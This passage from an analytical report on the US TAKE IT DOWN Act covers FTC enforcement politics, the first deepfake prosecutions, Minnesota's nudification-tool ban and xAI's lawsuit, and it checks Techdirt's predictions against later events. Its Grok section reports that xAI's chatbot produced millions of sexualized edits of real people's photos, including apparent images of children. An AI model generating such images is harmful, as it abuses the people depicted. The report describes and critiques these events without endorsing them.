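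The ruling may have changed less in practice than in law. According to the law firm Weil, the White House already had significant influence over the FTC's enforcement agenda, and the old protection may mainly have given commissioners from the opposing party a voice. That voice could still have been useful here, because a Democratic commissioner could have objected publicly to a politically motivated investigation. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) also notes that within days of the ruling, the FTC issued a policy statement on AI that closely followed the administration's agenda. Future presidents of either party will have the same control.

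The FTC says it is enforcing the Act to protect victims, above all children. When enforcement began in May 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in the FTC's announcement that the Act gave it "an effective tool to protect minors against this form of abuse". The agency also opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore valid requests. In an FTC announcement eight days earlier, Ferguson had linked this work to the White House, calling it "a top priority for this agency and this administration" and referring to the "Trump-Vance FTC".

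An FTC that follows the president's wishes can still help victims. When the House passed the bill, Public Knowledge worried about both the FTC's independence and its capacity. If the agency lacks the staff or the will to act, victims lose out because they cannot sue a platform under Section 3 themselves.

### Trump's remark about using the bill "for myself"

In his March 2025 address to Congress, before the House had passed the bill, Trump praised Berry, promised to sign it and added, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too, if you don't mind". He explained that "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". According to Masnick, Congress laughed. He took the remark as "an explicit promise" to turn the law against critics.

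Trump did not mention false requests or name anything he wanted removed, and he may have been joking. A president can also be the victim of fake nudes and could properly use the Act to have them removed. But Trump complained about how people treat him online, not about intimate images, so Masnick had good reason to be concerned.

Soon after the speech, EFF suggested that one possible target was a fabricated video of Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet, which had appeared on screens at the federal housing department. EFF argued that the phrase "sexually explicit conduct" in the Act's definition is open to interpretation and does not necessarily require nudity. But the Act takes that phrase from federal criminal law, where it means acts such as intercourse and masturbation, or a lascivious display of the genitals, and does not include kissing someone's feet. Miers first cites the video as satire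 that the Act's "broad definitions" could reach, but later, more accurately, includes it among items that people could report "even if they don't meet the statute's actual definition".

Trump would be able to get the video removed under the Act only if a platform deleted it without reviewing it, or reviewed it and deleted it out of fear. EFF asks what website would refuse an elected official with the power to start an investigation. *Trump v. Slaughter* makes that question more pressing, since Trump could now fire the commissioners who decide whether to penalize a refusal. But a president can pressure platforms without this Act. Masnick himself has described how Pam Bondi, then attorney general, got Meta and Apple to remove groups and apps she disliked.

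Realistic nude satire is in more danger. Miers notes that Meta used to allow close-up nudity photoshopped onto a public figure as commentary. Such a picture counts as a digital forgery under the Act if it could pass for authentic, and the removal duty has no exception for satire. The problem here is the law's design rather than its abuse, since Trump could have the picture taken down with a completely truthful request.

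### Would the FTC choose its targets politically?

Miers predicted in June 2025 that the FTC would enforce the Act unevenly. She wrote that X hosts large volumes of NCII with little visible oversight, and saw "no reason to believe" that a Trump-controlled FTC would go after Musk's services. She expected smaller sites with fewer connections to be far more exposed, especially those serving LGBTQ+ users and marginalized creators. She and Goldman also expected pressure on adult sites. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative administration, calls for eliminating online pornography, and Miers considers the Act a ready-made way to pursue that goal.

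The prediction about X depended heavily on Musk's friendship with Trump, and the two men fell out publicly in the same month. The danger to LGBTQ+ sites depends partly on false removal requests. One of Miers's examples is a picture of a shirtless transgender person discussing chest surgery. The Act's definition includes the "post-pubescent female nipple", so the FTC's view of who is female could affect whether the Act covers the picture. But a hostile stranger who wanted it removed would have to pose as the person in it or as their representative.

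The FTC's conduct under its other powers gives Miers some support. Masnick reported in Techdirt in June 2026 that the agency had sued a transgender health nonprofit one month after a federal court found its investigation of the group unconstitutional. The case shows that a target can win in court and still face further action from the agency.

In September 2025, before the removal duty took effect, the FTC and Utah's Consumer Protection Division settled with Aylo, which owns the adult site Pornhub. They had accused it of unfair and deceptive practices for hosting thousands of items of CSAM and NCII while claiming to prohibit them. Aylo agreed to make extensive changes to how it prevents and removes such material and to pay Utah $5 million, with another $10 million due if it breaks the agreement.

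Pfefferkorn accepted that reducing this material was a worthwhile aim but argued in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn* (2025) that the settlement would help offenders. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, so platforms that scan uploads voluntarily can pass what they find to the police. If the government orders the scanning, a court may treat the platform as the government's agent and the scans as warrantless searches, and exclude the evidence. She also called the settlement a "stalking horse" for the Project 2025 agenda and a way to control lawful speech.

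Her Fourth Amendment argument concerns a specific legal risk that defendants can test in court. The charge about motive is harder to establish, because the allegations concerned illegal or nonconsensual material and the investigation grew out of a New York Times column from December 2020, four years before Trump returned to office.

Bond answered fears of political enforcement by arguing that an FTC inclined to target platforms could already do so under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. The Aylo settlement gives his argument some support because it did not rely on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But the complaint relied in part on the gap between what the company promised and what it hosted. Under the Act, the FTC needs to show only that a platform failed to honour a valid request, even if the platform broke no promise. It can also seek a civil penalty for the first violation,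 which its general power does not normally allow.

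## What has happened since the Act became law

Prosecutors could enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act from May 2025, a year before the FTC could. Much of the early record therefore concerns its criminal provisions, the part of the law that worried Techdirt's writers least.

### The first prosecutions

On 7 April 2026, James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio said it believed he was the first person convicted under the Act (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*).

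Between December 2024 and June 2025, Strahler sent harassing messages to at least six women, including real and AI-generated nude images of them. He sent one victim's co-workers fabricated videos of her in sex acts with her father. He also demanded nude photos from the women's mothers and threatened to circulate the fakes if they refused. Other images used the faces of boys from his community. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, and he posted more than 700 images to a site dedicated to child sexual abuse.

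Local police had dealt with Strahler before the Act existed. Beck recounts in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, a July 2026 survey of the first cases, that two days after the first woman went to the police, Strahler admitted sending the messages. He received a protective order, but three months later one of the woman's co-workers began getting the images.

On 8 September a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. At most two of those years come from the Act, because its forgery charge concerned adults and carried a two-year maximum. The rest are for offences that predate the Act. The forgery charge could cover only what he published after 19 May 2025, a few weeks before his arrest. It did fill a gap, because Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes, according to Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

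Two cases in New York depend more on the Act itself. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced charges against Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez on 20 May 2026 in *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Prosecutors allege that Shannon posted at least 360 albums of deepfakes depicting about 90 women, and that Hernandez posted about 113 albums depicting about 50. One of Hernandez's albums allegedly used graduation pictures from a high school yearbook. The alleged victims include politicians, so the defendants could dispute the Act's public-concern element at trial, although that defence is weak for fake pornography on an adult site.

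The government has also used the Act against whole sites. On 12 June the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security announced that, after an alert from Italian authorities, they had seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which published sexual fakes of famous women. The Act's forfeiture rules are in Section 2. Beck attributes the seizure power to the removal requirements in Section 3, but that section provides only for FTC enforcement. The seizures matter to Techdirt's argument because sites like these have no reason to join the voluntary hash-sharing schemes that Masnick prefers. The government can use Section 2 against at least some of them without a takedown system, though not against the copies that users have posted elsewhere.

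Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals panel found that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material at home if the material depicts no real child. Miers expects the Act's rules on forgeries of minors to fail in court, but this ruling does not affect them because they apply only to images of identifiable people.

### Grok's sexualized images

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to The Independent, it could undress people, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual positions. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people.

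The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized with the help of AI, which scales up to about 3 million images. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

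Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate, because the sample is so big, but it matters more for the estimate of images of children. That estimate is based on a count of 101, which could easily have been 80 or 120, giving a total between roughly 18,000 and 28,000. Classification is a bigger problem for both estimates. CCDH did not examine the prompts, so it could not separate edits of a real person's photo from pictures of invented people.

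The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Its article, reproduced in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record (2026), describes an analysis of 525,000 images from the first week of January. One AI model identified images containing women, a second classified them as sexual or not, and people checked a selection. The estimate must be an extrapolation, since it exceeds the number of images analysed. It is compatible with CCDH's figure because it covers fewer days and only women.

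A person whose picture Grok had altered could ask X to delete the result, but the Act's deadline for platforms to start honoring such requests was still more than four months away. Section 2, which covered realistic nudes, was already in force, but Grok posted the images at users' request, so it is unclear who would count as having "knowingly" published them.

Many of the images may also fall outside the Act because, as Pfefferkorn noted in Techdirt, they showed people in bikinis or lingerie. The Act could still cover an image of a clothed person if the edit added sexual fluids or explicit sexual conduct. Neither CCDH nor the Times used the Act's definition in its count, so their totals do not measure how many images platforms would now have to remove.

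Techdirt's writers mainly feared that the Act would make platforms remove too much, but platforms may still leave up many images made with a tool like Grok. If someone asks for ten different edits, the victim has to find and report all ten images, because the platform only has to look for identical copies of each one. Pfefferkorn acknowledges this burden but adds that, without a report from the victim, a platform may have no way to know that an image is not consensual pornography.

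### The FTC's letters and guidance

On 11 May 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies to remind them of the coming deadline. According to the FTC (2026), the companies included Meta, Alphabet, X, TikTok, Reddit, Discord and the dating firms Bumble and Match Group.

Miers had predicted that the FTC would leave Musk's services alone, and X's place on the list is mild evidence against that. But sending a reminder takes little effort, and leaving X out would have been conspicuous. X also remained an obvious candidate for scrutiny. In July, two months after the duty began, Beck wrote that users were still frequently replying to women's ordinary pictures with requests for Grok to sexualize them.

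When enforcement began on 19 May, the FTC opened its complaint site, which also takes reports of platforms that have no removal process. The FTC advised platforms on tracking numbers and hash matching, and told them to "be prepared to demonstrate compliance". In practice, that means keeping a record of each request and how the platform responded.

Pfefferkorn has "some qualms" about whether Congress can require platforms to look for copies. Federal law on child sexual abuse material requires platforms to report what they discover but not to search for it, and she says the constitutional reasons for that limit give her pause here too. She presumably means the Fourth Amendment problem with government-ordered searches that she raised about the Aylo settlement. The Act's requirement is narrower than general scanning because it applies only after someone reports a particular image.

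The FTC next sent letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, according to MLex's *US FTC warns companies about compliance with TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). In its template letter, the FTC warns recipients about failing to give people a way to request removal and threatens penalties. It also states that the letter is not a formal finding of a violation.

Some recipients might dispute that the Act covers them. A site that delivers a fake nude privately to the customer who ordered it may not be publishing anything. The FTC would then have to rely on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which the letter also mentions. San Francisco's city attorney has tried to cut off distribution instead, demanding on 16 July that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores, Beck reports.

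In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to the complaint site if a picture is still up after 48 hours. On 12 October the FTC (2026) announced an ordinary deception suit against Digital Forensics, a firm that sells help to victims of sextortion, or blackmail with intimate images. The FTC accused the firm of misleading victims about what it could do for them.

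As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign of an FTC case against a platform under Section 3. Six and a half months is a short time for an agency to investigate a company and go to court, so the absence of a case does not mean that platforms are complying or that the FTC has lost interest. It is also weak evidence about Goldman's main worry, that the FTC would use investigations to influence what sites allow, because a site that quietly bans nudity to end an inquiry might leave no public record of the reason.

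### The figures that would reveal misuse

On the day the removal duty took effect, Pfefferkorn used her Techdirt piece to ask platforms to include requests under the Act in their transparency reports. Many platforms already publish these reports once or twice a year, with figures on matters such as copyright complaints and government demands. She thought the removal process could do a lot of good, as victims in her research feared that anyone who looked them up online would find the images. But she also called the Act "a recipe for rampant abuse", and wrote that only the platforms would know whether the process was helping victims or being abused.

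Her list includes the number of requests received, the share refused as invalid, the number of removals later reversed, and the number of different people the requests concerned. She also asked which companies file requests as victims' agents, how platforms judge validity, and whether they let uploaders appeal.

The refusal rate, the most obvious measure of misuse, can be very misleading. Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 requests, 100 of them false. The first checks every request and refuses 80 of the false ones, while the second deletes whatever people report. Their refusal rates are 8% and 0%, so the second platform appears to have no problem with false requests. Counting reversals would reveal some of its mistakes, but only if uploaders learn why their pictures were removed and have a way to object, and the Act guarantees neither.

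Figures on who sends takedown requests would help. In the Google image-search sample that Urban and colleagues studied, one woman sent more than half of the copyright requests, which a total alone would not have shown. Pfefferkorn expects filing requests on other people's behalf to become a "growth industry". An agent that files thousands of requests might be sparing victims a miserable task or reporting lawful pornography in bulk. The share of its requests that careful platforms refuse would help show which.

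Some of the other numbers could be misleading. Pfefferkorn doubts that any platform will publish its average removal time unless that average is under 48 hours. Even an average of ten hours could hide a few requests that took a week. Platforms may also classify the same picture differently. A minor's nude selfie could be recorded as a request under the Act, child sexual abuse material, a copyright complaint or a breach of the site's own rules.

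Pfefferkorn accepted that reports on the first half of 2026 might come too soon, but she wanted figures by the end of the year. The first full half-year under the removal duty ends on 31 December 2026, so no half-yearly report can cover it yet, though quarterly reports could show something sooner. The Act does not require platforms to publish anything, but the records they keep for the FTC would supply most of what she wants. Without published figures, the public will probably learn of a false request only when an uploader discovers it and complains, as the journalist Stephen Totilo did after a bad copyright notice.

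### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota has passed a law regulating the tools used to make fake nude images. House File 1606, which took effect on 1 August 2026, prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not show them. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July to block the law on First Amendment grounds, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026).

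Masnick (2026) responded in Techdirt with *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*. He wrote that nudify apps were bad, that people should judge those who use them, and that Grok's pictures of people in bathing suits deserved the same contempt. He objected to how the legislature had drafted the law, as he had with the federal Act.

Masnick's argument draws on a 2020 decision in which Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the state's older law against sharing NCII. The court refused to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech and applied strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction on speech to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The older law met that standard because it defined the images precisely, punished only intentional sharing without consent, and had seven exemptions, including one for matters of public interest. Masnick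 argued that House File 1606 is not limited to nonconsensual images, so a company could be liable when someone edits a photo of themselves.

The 2020 decision is also useful for judging the federal Act, although it does not bind federal courts. Section 2 has limits much like those of the older Minnesota law, but Section 3 lacks the exemptions. Masnick's 2026 reasoning therefore supports a narrower position than his April 2025 claim that the whole bill was unconstitutional.

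District Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July. xAI had requested it three days before the law took effect and nearly three months after it was signed, and Frank thought the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. In *Judge To xAI*, Masnick (2026) found this reasoning odd because a single edit could cost the company $500,000. He also criticized xAI, which had told the court it would have to restrict Grok's image editing but had announced no changes that he could find. He reported that the ACLU of Minnesota, which had backed an earlier version of the bill, opposed the final one.

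Frank refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, again citing xAI's delay. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while the suit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI told that court that Grok has "rigorous protections" against sexualizing real people, and it has begun suing users it accuses of evading them.

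Masnick's claim that the law "pretty clearly cannot survive strict scrutiny" still goes further than any of these rulings. The October order is the most encouraging for him, because courts normally consider a challenger's chance of winning before granting an injunction.

### Techdirt's predictions and the record

| Author and date | Prediction | Record up to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Masnick, December 2024 | People will inevitably abuse the removal system | Unknown. Platforms hold the evidence, and the first full half-year of requests is not over |
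| Masnick, March 2025 | Trump will use the law against his critics | The FTC's known letters went to large platforms and nudify companies, not to critics. Private removal requests would not show up there |
| Masnick, April 2025 | The law violates the First Amendment | Unresolved. Strahler pleaded guilty, so his case went to no trial, and the Minnesota suit concerns a state law |
| Miers, June 2025 | The FTC will spare X | X received the same reminder as 14 other companies. With no sign of a Section 3 case against any platform, there is nothing to compare |
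| Miers and Goldman, June 2025 | The FTC will put pressure on adult sites | The Aylo settlement fits, but it did not use the Act. The FTC's May 2026 warnings went to nudify tools |
| Goldman, June 2025 | The FTC will gain leverage from investigations alone | Unknown. The effects could stay out of public view |
| Pfefferkorn, May 2026 | People will use the Act to report bikini deepfakes it does not cover | Unknown without figures from platforms |
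| Masnick, August 2026 | Minnesota's nudification ban cannot survive strict scrutiny | Undecided. An appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October |
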